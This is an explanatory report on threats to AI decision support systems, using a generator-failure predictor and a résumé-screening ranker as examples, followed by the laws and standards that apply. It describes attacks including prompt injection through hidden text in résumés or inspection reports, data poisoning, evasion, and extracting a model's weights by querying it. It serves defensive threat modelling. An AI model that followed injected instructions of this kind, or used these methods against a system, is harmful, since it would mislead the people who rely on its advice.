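# Securing AI decision support systems: threats and standard safeguards

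## What AI decision support is and how an attack on it causes harm

An AI decision support system is software whose output informs a person's decision. Hospitals use these systems to flag patients whose condition may worsen, employers use them to rank job applicants, and plant operators use them to predict which machine will break down. The system's output, called its advice, can be a score, ranking, alert, summary or recommendation. The decision-maker is the person who accepts, changes or rejects that advice.

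Securing an AI decision support system involves the usual work on passwords, networks and software updates, but that work is not enough. An attacker can cause harm without taking over any equipment, by leading a person to make the wrong decision. The attacker may falsify the system's inputs, tamper with its model, alter its output, or exploit the way people check that output.

### Advising, deciding and acting

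In a power plant, for example, sensors on a generator record vibration, temperature and voltage. A model processes the measurements, and the operator's screen shows a warning that the generator will probably fail within 30 days. The operator can then shut the generator down, send someone to inspect it, or leave it running. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, use nearly the same example in their guidance on AI in industrial plant, in which an imaginary company wants 30 days' notice of generator failures to cut downtime and maintenance costs.

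Here the software advises. If it booked the shutdown itself and the maintenance crew carried out the booking without review, it would decide. If it were connected to the generator's circuit breaker and opened it, it would act. Advising, deciding and acting are control functions, meaning roles a system can play in controlling a process, and decision support is the advising function. The same model with the same sensor readings could perform any of the three, depending on what the organisation has connected it to and who makes the final decision.

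The OECD's (2022) scheme for classifying AI systems, which many regulators know, similarly distinguishes model outputs that a human acts on from those that an "actuator", a machine that carries out the physical step, acts on. It describes forecasting as "generally used for decision support" and gives the prediction of failures as an example.

An older paper from automation research, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), makes finer distinctions. It separates four tasks that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each can be done at any level from fully manual to fully automatic. The generator system automates acquisition and analysis almost entirely, may propose a course of action, and leaves the choice and its execution to people. The label "advisory"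 gives little indication of how much of the work the operator still sees. An operator who reads the gauges and also gets a score is in a much better position to disagree than one who gets only the score.

### How a model arrives at advice

A predictive model is a trained model that turns case data (the measurements, records and documents about the case at hand) into a score, a class or a forecast. To build one for the generator, engineers collect years of past readings and label each stretch by whether a failure followed within 30 days. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until the outputs match those labels as closely as possible. In use, the model receives this week's readings and returns a score, such as 0.83. The software issues a warning because the score is above the threshold, which somebody set at 0.7. An attacker who raised the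 threshold to 0.9 would suppress this warning without changing any reading or parameter.

OECD notes that the associations such a model derives from training data can fail in settings that differ meaningfully from those data. A new type of bearing might be enough of a difference to cause this.

A language model reads text and writes an answer piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the text so far. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. For advice about a particular plant, the software often looks up passages in a reference library, such as manuals and old repair reports, and adds them to the model's input along with the operator's question and the developer's instructions. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a plant change the model's reference material without retraining the model. The model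 can fabricate a plausible statement, and the wording may not reveal that it is fabricated.

A system can combine both kinds, with a predictive model computing the 0.83 and a language model writing the paragraph that explains it. The OECD notes that combining models often improves accuracy but also lets errors propagate and multiply, especially when a downstream model does not properly account for the uncertainty in its inputs.

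### From case data to action, and back

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, write the core of the process as a chain:

x → AI model → (ŷ, e) → H → y_h

An attacker can corrupt something at every step of AI decision support. The model takes in the case data x and returns a prediction ŷ with an explanation e. The human H reads both and makes a decision y_h. In the generator example, that decision then leads to an action, the action has a result, and the plant may use the record of that result to retrain the model.

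**Case data.** An evasion attack changes case data so that a trained model gives the wrong output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's attack taxonomy, describes the typical form as an altered input that stays close to the original but shifts the prediction to one the attacker chose. For example, an intruder on the plant network might reduce the peaks in the vibration signal so that the model rates a worn bearing as sound.

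If a language model reads documents in the case data, an attacker can also use prompt injection, which means placing text in the model's input that the model follows as an instruction, although the people running the system did not intend it to. For example, a contractor's inspection report could contain a line telling the model to describe the generator as fit for service. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to the way these systems combine untrusted material with a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer.

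**The model and what it draws on.** Poisoning means corrupting training data, a reference library or feedback so that later advice is wrong. Someone with access to the historical records could relabel past failures as normal running, and the next model trained on them would give too little weight to signs of failure. A false page in the manual that a language model looks up has a similar effect without any training. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning more narrowly, as interference during the training stage, and they include attacks that change the model's parameters directly, for instance through a supplier. The wider sense is more useful for defending a decision support system, because in each case the damage is done before the operator asks a question.

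**Advice and explanation.** An attacker can rewrite the advice between the model and the screen, which requires no machine learning. Fan and colleagues studied a subtler attack that changes only how the explanation presents a wrong answer, leaving the input, the model and the displayed answer unchanged. In one of their scenarios, intermediate software in a financial assistant intercepts the explanation text on its way to the web page. In their study of over 200 participants, people reported nearly the same trust in wrong answers with such explanations as in correct answers with ordinary ones. These trust scores indicate how convincing the explanations were, but are only indirect evidence of how often people would have acted on them.

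**The decision-maker.** Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it, or to miss problems the system did not flag. It can lead an operator to shut down a healthy generator because of a warning, or to walk past a rattling one because the screen shows no warning. An attacker who suppresses a warning leaves the operator with nothing on the screen to question. Attackers can also use false alarms to reduce the operator's trust in the system. According to CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a brief from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, false alarms can desensitise operators to alerts of an actual attack.

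**Action and feedback.** Staff act on decisions through work orders, messages and phone calls, all of which someone can forge. An attacker can also falsify the record of what happened afterwards. If an intruder uses a technician's account to log "no fault found" after every correct warning, retraining on those entries makes the model score real faults lower, and the effect outlasts the intruder's access. Feedback can be incomplete even without tampering. If the operator takes the generator out of service and nobody opens it up, the plant's staff never find out whether it would have failed. Exposure to these problems depends on whether and how the model changes after installation. A fixed model does not learn from this feedback, and the OECD calls models based on static data comparatively more stable than those that keep learning in operation.

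### Attack and ordinary error

Most wrong advice is probably not caused by an attack. Sensors drift, production processes change until the training data no longer describe the plant, and language models generate false statements. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such flaws, including inaccuracy, from their taxonomy of attacks. But a falsified reading can look identical to a faulty one on the operator's screen.

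What the plant should do next depends on the cause. Replacing the vibration sensor solves the problem if the sensor is broken, but if an intruder is altering its signal, the new sensor will soon report the same false values, and the plant will have lost time it could have used to block the intruder's access.

Independent faults in two sensors seldom produce false readings that agree with each other, but an attacker can make the false readings agree and choose when this happens. A model that is right in 95 per cent of ordinary cases may therefore be wrong in nearly all the cases an attacker picks, so its accuracy in normal operation cannot be used to put an upper limit on the damage from an attack.

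### The probability of harm

For a single attempted attack, the chance of harm breaks down as follows:

P(harm) = P(advice corrupted) × P(person follows it, given corruption) × P(later checks miss it, given both)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly if "harm" means that all three events occur. "Following" includes doing nothing because the system showed no warning. Later checks are any steps that might still catch the mistake, such as an engineer's review of the work order.

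In a hypothetical plant, one attack attempt in five corrupts the advice, the operator follows corrupted advice six times in ten, and later checks miss the mistake half the time. The chance that an attempt causes harm is then 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6 per cent. Halving any one factor halves this chance, so a plant that cannot make its model harder to fool may gain as much from better review. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts at these odds has a chance of 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46 per cent, of causing harm at least once.

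The words "given corruption" and "given both" carry much of the weight. Suppose that half of the attempts come from intruders who reach only the vibration feed. The other half come from intruders who can also falsify the evidence used for checking, here the temperature readings and the maintenance log. The figures, again invented, might look like this:

| What the intruder can falsify | Advice corrupted | Person follows it, given corruption | Checks miss it, given both | Harm |
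|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration feed only | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.0045 |
| Vibration feed and checking evidence | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.1155 |
| Equal mix of both | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

An attacker who can also alter the evidence people use to check the model's output raises all three factors. Because the model uses temperature as well as vibration, a false vibration signal with a matching temperature moves the score further than a false vibration signal alone. The operator glances at the temperature gauge, the engineer opens the log, and neither finds anything odd.

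The bottom row is the earlier example, and about 96 per cent of its harm comes from the intruders with the wider access. A team that ignored the dependence and averaged each column over the two kinds of intruder would get 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.035, little more than half the true figure. A plant could easily make the same mistake by measuring how often its operators catch wrong advice in a drill where every other instrument reads correctly, then applying that rate to an attack that also falsifies those instruments.

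The formula leaves out attacks meant to make the system unavailable or to extract confidential data from it, aims that Vassilev and colleagues list alongside corrupting its output. It also leaves out cases where an operator, worn down by false alarms, ignores a correct one, because the harm there comes from rejecting good advice.

### The person between output and action

When an AI system only advises, a wrong output has no effect until somebody acts on it. CISA and ASD's ACSC see this as an advantage. A plant can put recommendations through its existing process for approving changes, whereas if a system adjusts equipment directly, trouble can escalate before the operators know of it.

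The person is a safeguard, however, only if they have independent evidence, enough time and the authority to say no. A handheld vibration meter or an experienced technician listening to the machine can provide independent evidence, but a second screen fed from the same database as the model cannot. A warning of failure within thirty days leaves ample time for either check, while a warning of failure within ten minutes leaves almost none. Authority is harder to identify from a system diagram. An operator who must justify every refusal to a manager, but never an acceptance, has formal authority and a strong reason not to use it. The person also needs skill, and people who rely on the system for years may lose the ability to run the plant without it.

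Security teams often contain risky software by limiting what it can do. For a model that advises operators on a generator, they might allow read-only access to plant data and no route to the circuit breaker. These limits stop a compromised model from tripping the generator itself, but they don't stop it from falsely telling operators that bearing temperature is normal and the generator can run until the next scheduled outage. In presenting its classification scheme, OECD (2022) rated GPT-3, an early large language model, as low in autonomy, reasoning that a person has to act before generated text has any use. The rating fairly describes who acts, but it doesn't measure how much damage the text can do. A hospital system that summarizes patient records may be unable to prescribe drugs, but if its summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, the doctor who reads it may prescribe penicillin.

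## Mapping the system, its attackers and the limits of its role

Threat modelling means working out who could attack a system, how, and with what result, before choosing safeguards. For decision support, it starts with the decision the system informs, because the same ranking software can do far more harm when it sorts patients than when it sorts newsletters.

Résumé screening is a good example because the applicants, who have the strongest motive to fool the system, also write most of its case data. A hypothetical engineering company receives 2,000 applications for 20 posts. A predictive model rented from a supplier scores each application, and a language model writes a three-line summary of it. A recruiter reads down the ranked list and picks 100 people to interview.

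### Drawing the map

1. Write down the decision and its worst credible outcome. Here the decision is whom to interview. One unqualified applicant who bluffs his way in costs the company an afternoon. A ranking that shuts out a whole group of suitable people for a year is far worse, and the company may never notice, because it doesn't meet the people it rejects. In *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023), MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, advises operators to define unacceptable consequences first, then decide whether to use AI at all and how far to go in securing it.

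2. Draw the data flows. Use boxes for people, programs and stores of data, and arrows for what passes between them. Include the hiring results that return to the supplier for retraining. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, the opening page of a security catalogue called the AI Exchange, suggests drawing instructions and actions as well as data, and giving every component an owner.

3. Record for every input who can write to it. The résumé database belongs to the company, but 2,000 strangers write to it. The cut-off score and the language model's standing instructions are inputs too, and people often forget them because they rarely change.

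4. Mark the trust boundaries, which are the places where data from one party enter something another party relies on. The upload form is one. So are the supplier's software updates and the connection that carries scores to the recruiter's screen.

5. List attackers by motive and access. An applicant wants an interview and controls one file. A supplier has the model and its updates, and an intruder at the supplier has them as well. An insider, perhaps a recruiter with a friend among the applicants, may be able to edit scores. Criminals want personal data to sell, or payment for coaching applicants past the software. A state that wants an agent inside a defence contractor can afford to combine several of these routes.

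6. Rank the threats by consequence and ease. OWASP's factors for judging likelihood include the attacker's access, skill, budget and motive, the risk of getting caught, and the number of potential attackers.

Motive can completely change a threat's ranking. In OWASP's example, a patient who photographs a rash for diagnosis normally gains nothing from fooling the model, unless a diagnosis would support a compensation claim against a restaurant.

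For the last step, Microsoft's guidance on AI risk assessment includes a sample matrix that rates theft of a model by querying it as high in likelihood and low in impact, and poisoning as low in likelihood and high in impact. These are starting values, and Microsoft suggests that security architects, machine learning engineers and testers fill in their own. The résumé company has reason to do so, because although the theft of its supplier's model would matter little in itself, applicants could use a stolen copy to work out what to write.

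### What STRIDE finds and what it misses

STRIDE is a checklist from conventional software security, devised at Microsoft in the late 1990s and named for the initials of six kinds of threat. A team goes through the data-flow diagram and asks which of the six could happen at each box and arrow, starting with those at a trust boundary.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Example in résumé screening |
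|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as someone else | An applicant sends a reference from an address that resembles a former employer's |
| Tampering | Changes data or software without permission | An intruder edits one applicant's score in the database |
| Repudiation | Denies an act that nobody can prove | Someone changes the cut-off through a login that five recruiters share |
| Information disclosure | Obtains data they have no right to see | A thief copies home addresses and salary histories |
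| Denial of service | Makes the system unusable | A program floods the upload form on closing day |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers beyond their role | A faulty permission lets a recruiter rewrite the scoring rules |

STRIDE is quick and works well on the ordinary software around a model, where many of the easiest attacks are. It works less well for catching an applicant who discovers that the model rewards certain phrases and fills a résumé with them. Because he applies under his own name, through the proper form, with no more access than anyone else, the attack could work even if every component passed a STRIDE review.

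A hidden instruction in a résumé fits the list somewhat better, as elevation of privilege, because the applicant's text gains the authority of an instruction from the employer. But reviewers won't think to look for it unless they already know that language models can fail to distinguish between the two.

### Three catalogues of threats to AI

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a public catalogue organised around the attacker's progress. Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, and lists techniques for achieving them. For example, a firm that coaches applicants might read the supplier's technical blog (Reconnaissance), buy a trial account (AI Model Access), and then train its own model to imitate the supplier's (AI Attack Staging). MITRE warns that attackers can do some of this staging offline, which makes it hard to counter. ATLAS is most useful for turning a vague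 worry into a sequence of steps that a tester can try.

The catalogue also grades the evidence for each technique as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. Feasible means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and Realized means that attackers have used it in real incidents. The broad technique of acquiring public AI artifacts, such as software, data and model parameters, is Realized. The narrower technique of acquiring datasets is only Demonstrated, and mining conference papers for a target's methods is only Feasible. These grades help a team decide what to test first, but they don't measure how often anyone attacks résumé screeners. Anyone citing ATLAS should note the version, because MITRE now updates it monthly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, count more than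 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one phase of work with industry.

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) takes the defender's view, unlike ATLAS, which takes the attacker's. It divides a system into its environment, AI platform, AI model and AI data. For each threat, it lists the relevant controls from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, and the risk that remains after they are applied. It selects 100 controls in all. Of the three, it is the easiest to adopt for an organisation that already runs security assessments under NIST's rules. NIST had not revised its catalogue for AI when *SAFE-AI* was written, but has since begun drafting AI overlays.

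Kressel and colleagues are unusually frank in the column on remaining risk, where they write repeatedly that limiting access does not deal with insiders, who already have it. But the recruiter is not among their four parts of the system. They reproduce NIST's warning about automation bias and suggest human spot checks against manipulated documents, so they treat the person as a safeguard but not as a part of the system that someone might attack. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security treats human oversight as a target in its own threat model.

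The OWASP AI Exchange is the best starting point for a team with no such assessment process. It groups attackers' goals into disclosing, deceiving and disrupting, and provides a decision tree of plain questions about the system. If the model classifies inputs, the team should consider evasion. If the system puts outsiders' text into a prompt, such as a retrieved résumé in OWASP's example, the team should consider prompt injection. Other questions cover who trains and runs the model, which determines what the company must protect on its own and what it must demand from its supplier.

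The tree also helps rule out threats. A company whose training data are not sensitive need not spend money on stopping attackers from reconstructing the data. In OWASP's second example, prompt injection is only theoretical because leaked data are the sole concern and the system cannot send data out. That reasoning needs more care in decision support. The résumé company's concern is a false summary, which does its damage as soon as the recruiter reads it, even if no data leave the system.

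All three catalogues overlap heavily with one another and with STRIDE. Copying a model by querying it is called "model exposure" in SAFE-AI, exfiltration through an inference interface in ATLAS and "input-output harvesting" in OWASP, and it would fall under information disclosure in STRIDE. A team that combines the lists will count this attack four times, so it should keep one row per attack and note the other names beside it. The mappings also go out of date. The copy of ATLAS in SAFE-AI has 14 tactics and lacks two from the 2026 version, which cover moving through a network and communicating with compromised systems.

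### Theft and outage

Repeated queries can show an attacker what changes a score. Suppose the supplier's model is a logistic regression, a common and simple kind, which computes the probability p that an applicant is suitable from n features of the résumé:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a feature, such as years of experience, and each w is the weight the model gives it. The attacker submits a made-up résumé and gets a score of 0.50, or odds of 1 to 1. He adds a welding certificate, changes nothing else, and gets 0.60, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The certificate therefore multiplies anyone's odds by 1.5. An applicant who would have scored 0.62 can claim the certificate and score 0.71, enough to pass a cut-off of 0.70.

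With n features, the equation has n + 1 unknown numbers, so 21 well-chosen queries reveal an entire 20-feature model if the attacker sees exact scores. If he sees only pass or fail, he can still vary one feature and repeatedly halve the range in which the answer flips, narrowing it about a thousandfold in ten queries. More complicated models can't be solved this way, but the attacker can train an imitation on the inputs and outputs he collects.

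An ordinary applicant can learn very little by testing how the system scores résumés, because he gets one answer, weeks later, from a person. Another customer of the same supplier can run these tests in an afternoon, and the logs of the company screening the résumés would not record them. The company should therefore ask the supplier what trial accounts can see and how many queries they can make. Showing score bands instead of exact scores reveals less to an attacker, but it also prevents recruiters from seeing which cases were close. Checking certificates with the issuing bodies may be more useful than either measure, because it exposes false claims even if the attacker knows every weight in the model.

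Attackers can also extract information about the training data. In membership inference, an attacker submits a person's record and judges from the details of the output whether it was in the training set. OWASP considers this a threat only where membership is itself sensitive. It could be sensitive here if an engineer's current employer could use it to learn that she had applied elsewhere. Kressel and colleagues recommend treating a model as sensitive once it has changed after exposure to sensitive data.

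Denial of service does the most damage when the attacker chooses the timing. An attacker can flood the system with requests, craft inputs that take an unusual amount of computing to process, or send chaff, which is plausible junk that wastes the time of the people who sort it. Losing the résumé ranker for a day is a nuisance in the middle of a month-long vacancy, but on the last morning before interviews it may lead the recruiter to skim the applications. A similar outage in a hospital ward's overnight warning system could lead to a patient's death, so how long a decision can wait is a better guide to spending than the number of users.

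An outage can also make deception possible. OWASP warns of systems that return an unfiltered or out-of-date answer when a component fails. An attacker who cannot defeat a filter may be able to get the unfiltered answer by crashing it. The company needs a tested fallback for making decisions without the AI system, and the software should stop visibly so that people know to use it. Rate limits help with flooding, but Kressel and colleagues expect some loss of service quality whatever the defender does.

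### The résumé screen, input by input

The table applies the procedure to the hypothetical company. Its entries come from reasoning about how such a system could fail, not from incident counts.

| Input | Who controls it | Threat | Effect on the decision | Candidate safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the résumé | Applicant | Evasion: false or padded claims chosen to raise the score | An unqualified person takes an interview place | Verify the claims that move the score most |
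| Hidden text in the file | Applicant or coaching firm | Prompt injection | The summary praises the applicant or omits a gap | Show the recruiter the original beside the summary |
| Number of applications | Anyone with the web address | Chaff on closing day | The recruiter has less time for each genuine applicant | Confirm identities, limit uploads, allow a later deadline |
| Criteria and cut-off | Personnel administrators | Insider change | Suitable people never appear on the list | Require two approvals and log each change by name |
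| Past hiring records | Personnel staff and the supplier | Poisoning | Later rankings favour or exclude a group | Record where data came from and test on a protected sample |
| Model and updates | Supplier | Corrupted model | Chosen applicants rise or fall | Score a fixed set of résumés before accepting each update |
| Queries to the model | Recruiters and the supplier's other customers | Extraction | Coached applicants learn what to write | Limit queries and restrict exact scores |
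| Ranked list in transit | Network and software administrators | Tampering | The recruiter sees a false order | Sign the results and compare them with the supplier's log |

For this company, the cut-off and the past hiring records rank first because an attack on either can produce the worst outcome identified in the first step. An insider could change the cut-off in seconds. False claims and hidden text rank next. They are easy to attempt and 2,000 people have a motive, but each success wastes only one interview place, and the interview gives the company another chance to catch the deception. At a defence contractor filling a single sensitive post, one convincing impostor could be the worst credible outcome, so false claims and hidden text would rank first.

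### How much authority to give the system

Once the map is finished, the company can choose to use no AI for this decision, let AI advise, or let AI act. Strictly speaking, software that rejects applicants without review decides rather than acts, but it belongs with the last option because nobody checks its output before it takes effect.

Using no AI deserves consideration. OWASP points out that removing an unnecessary AI component removes all of its AI-related risks. If the company had 40 applicants, a recruiter who spent six minutes on each could read them all in four hours, and the work a ranking model saved would not justify the added attack surface. At 2,000 applicants, the reading takes 200 hours. Tired readers make mistakes and dishonest ones can take bribes, so the AI system has to be compared with the human process as it actually runs.

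The system should act without review only when its errors can be reversed, which requires that somebody is likely to discover them in time. The software can safely merge duplicate applications by itself, since a clerk can separate them again. Rejections are hard to reverse in practice, because a wrongly rejected applicant seldom learns of the error and the post soon goes to someone else. The company might therefore let the system invite people to a cheap online test by itself, but require a person to review every rejection.

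Operators need enough time to check the AI system's advice properly, as they have with thirty days' warning of a generator failure. They can't do this for an electrical fault that would wreck the generator within a second, so plants leave such faults to protective relays, which have fixed limits and work without the AI system. If an action is irreversible and no such device exists, it is better to redesign the process to give people more time, or to keep AI out of it.

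The decision-maker also needs independent evidence, meaning evidence the attacker could not have written. Comparing the system's summary with the résumé doesn't verify the applicant's claims, because the applicant wrote the résumé. The decision-maker could instead call the university that awarded the degree. If nobody can obtain such evidence before the decision, the system should at most set the order in which people read the files, and people should still read every file.

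Kressel and colleagues recommend human approval for all actions by AI components with access to tools. That is a sensible default for actions with serious effects. But if the recruiter also had to approve 2,000 acknowledgement emails, she would soon stop reading what she approved, so her attention is better reserved for the rejections.

Even there, an advisory system becomes a deciding one when nobody has time to disagree with it. Suppose the recruiter has 20 hours for the whole vacancy. At six minutes each, she can examine 200 applications, so the ranking alone decides the other 1,800, however the contract describes the system's role. If an attacker adds 2,000 junk applications, the unread share rises from 90 to 95 per cent, which gives the system more authority without any change to its software.

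The company can regain some of that authority by having the recruiter spend 5 of her 20 hours on 50 applications drawn at random from those ranked too low for her to read otherwise. In the original pool of 2,000, if one in ten of those low-ranked applicants is suitable, the sample has a better than 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. This check works well for detecting a ranking that shuts out many suitable people, but it would probably miss an attack on a single named applicant, whose file has less than a 3 per cent chance of being in the sample.

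## Which safeguards standards and law expect

The main laws and standards share a core set of safeguards for AI decision support systems, although no single one lists every safeguard such a system should have. An organisation should restrict access to the data and the model, check inputs and outputs, record where data and models came from, and keep logs. It should also give a trained person the power to reject the system's advice, and have a way to carry on without the system. Much of this core is voluntary. As of November 2026, the European Union's main security rules for AI are law but don't yet apply, and NIST's AI-specific controls exist only as an unfinished outline.

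Regulators and courts can enforce a law. An organisation may choose to adopt a published standard, and a customer can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. Guidance is an agency's advice. A draft may still change, so a supplier who promises "compliance" with one is promising very little. The same document can also bind one organisation and not another. US federal agencies must use NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53, while a private engineering company can ignore it unless a contract or a regulator requires it.

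### When advice counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The résumé company might assume that this rule doesn't apply to it, because a recruiter makes the final decision. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

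In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a score about a person is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a negative assessment of a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The agency told the applicant the score and explained in general terms how it calculates scores, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would owe the applicant no explanation and the lender usually couldn't give one.

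The judgment concerned credit, so applying it to hiring is an inference, but the facts are similar. The recruiter has time to read only the top 200 of the 2,000 applications, so the company would struggle to argue that it doesn't draw strongly on the score. The Court set no percentage, so the company needs its own evidence of what recruiters do with the ranking, such as how often they depart from it and how long they spend on each file. Those records also help with security, because a recruiter who never departs from the ranking won't catch a corrupted one.

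American medical law comes at the same question from the other side, by asking when software is harmless enough to leave unregulated. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, decision support software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and patient monitors.
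2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it finalized in September 2022 and revised in January 2026. For the fourth condition, it recommends that suppliers describe the software's logic and development data in plain language, and point out missing or corrupted inputs. It doubts that clinicians can review a recommendation independently when a decision is urgent. In the 2026 revision, it said it would not enforce device rules against software that offers only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software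 otherwise qualifies.

A program that suggests antibiotics from a patient's record and shows the guideline behind each suggestion could meet all four conditions. A ward alarm that reads heart monitors and warns of imminent collapse would not, because it analyses signals and because the nurse has no time to review the basis for its warning.

The fourth condition concerns what the software lets a clinician review, whereas the ruling in SCHUFA depends on what the score's user actually does with the score. Software therefore does not become a device merely because a doctor who could check the basis of a recommendation never does. The condition is a good design test even outside medicine, but meeting it is little evidence of security. If an attacker has removed a penicillin allergy from the record, the doctor can review the full basis of the recommendation and find that it supports the wrong drug.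 Passing also takes the software out of device law, including section 524B of the same Act, which requires makers of connected devices to plan for vulnerabilities and list their software components. A hospital that buys exempt software should therefore ask for both in the contract.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the most specific of the binding laws. Articles 14 and 15 apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. A supplier can't exempt a ranking tool by describing the ranking as mere preparation for a human choice, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

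The generator model's status is less clear. The Act lists safety components used in running electricity supply, which may well include a model that a plant relies on to protect workers from an overheating machine. A model that predicts failures in order to cut maintenance costs may fall outside that category.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, although awareness alone may not change how people behave. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer would struggle to show that it had done so if it gave the job to a junior clerk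 who needs a manager's permission to disagree with the ranking.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later training. This would cover a résumé ranker that retrains on hires made from its own rankings. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum for accuracy or resistance to attack.

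These duties were due to apply to listed uses such as hiring from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for the listed uses, and the later one is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as many medical devices.

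During the delay, Article 32 of the GDPR still requires the résumé company to protect any personal data it handles with security appropriate to the risk, including regular testing of its measures. A company that buys a ranking tool now on a three-year contract will still be using it when the AI Act's duties begin, so the contract should specify who will meet them.

### From legal duties to specific controls

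Article 15 names attacks but leaves the choice of measures to the provider. NIST is writing more detailed instructions, called control overlays, which are voluntary. Each overlay adapts NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53, to one kind of system or situation. According to NIST, overlay writers select controls from the catalogue, modify them for particular risks and add advice on applying them. They can also fill in values that the catalogue leaves blank, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities.

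In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of its overlay for predictive AI, with two use cases that resemble the generator and résumé examples. The organisation updates the predictive maintenance model based on which maintenance proved necessary, and the candidate recruitment model based on later interviews and hires. Both cases go beyond decision support because the software automates work orders in the first and initial screening in the second. The outline's controls still suit an organisation that leaves those steps to people, but none of them addresses how well those people check the software's advice.

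NIST assumes that the user already has a security programme and has implemented the moderate baseline, a standard selection of controls for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. That baseline may suit the résumé company, but a hospital where a failed alarm could kill a patient should start from the high baseline. NIST has said it will revisit its assumption.

The outline contains draft advice on 11 controls and names 48 more for possible inclusion. Six of the 59 matter most for decision support, and only one of those, least privilege, has draft advice so far. The table gives the general meaning of the six controls in SP 800-53, and the generator examples are illustrations.

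| Control | What it asks for | In the moderate baseline? | Applied to the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Give each person and program only the access its task needs | Yes | The model's account can read sensor data but can't change the warning threshold |
| SI-10, input validation | Check that inputs are valid | Yes | Software rejects a vibration reading the sensor could not produce |
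| SI-15, output filtering | Check that outputs match the expected content | No | Software withholds a failure probability of 1.4 |
| SI-17, fail-safe procedures | Follow set steps when a specified failure occurs | No | If the data stop, the screen shows "no prediction" and tells the operator to begin manual inspections |
| SR-4, provenance | Document where systems, components and data came from | No | The plant can trace the model to the repair records behind it |
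| AU-2, event logging | Decide which events to log, and review the choice | Yes | The log holds every score, threshold change and operator response |

A plant that has met the moderate baseline will therefore have three of the six in some form. It may have no check on outputs, no set procedure for a failed model and no record of where the model came from, so those are the gaps to look at first. Even all six won't stop an attacker who sends a false but plausible vibration reading, because both the reading and the resulting score are valid in form.

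For AC-6, NIST suggests separate, unshared identities for the programs that train, run and monitor the model, each restricted to specific datasets and model files. An intruder who takes over the scoring program then can't use its account to rewrite the training records. For CM-4, which covers analysing changes before anyone makes them, NIST warns that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour. Moving the generator's threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 is such a change, and many organisations would let an administrator make it without review.

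The overlay is behind schedule. NIST first aimed for a public draft early in fiscal 2026. It later aimed to release drafts of an introductory volume and the predictive AI overlay by that year's third quarter, which ended on 30 June 2026. Neither draft appears on NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, as updated on 20 October 2026. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

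An executive order of 29 September 2026 required US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", so the COSAiS project (for Securing AI Systems) became COSIS. The new name has caused some confusion, but the overlays still cover ordinary predictive models. Older documents keep their old wording, so anyone searching for NIST material now has to try both terms.

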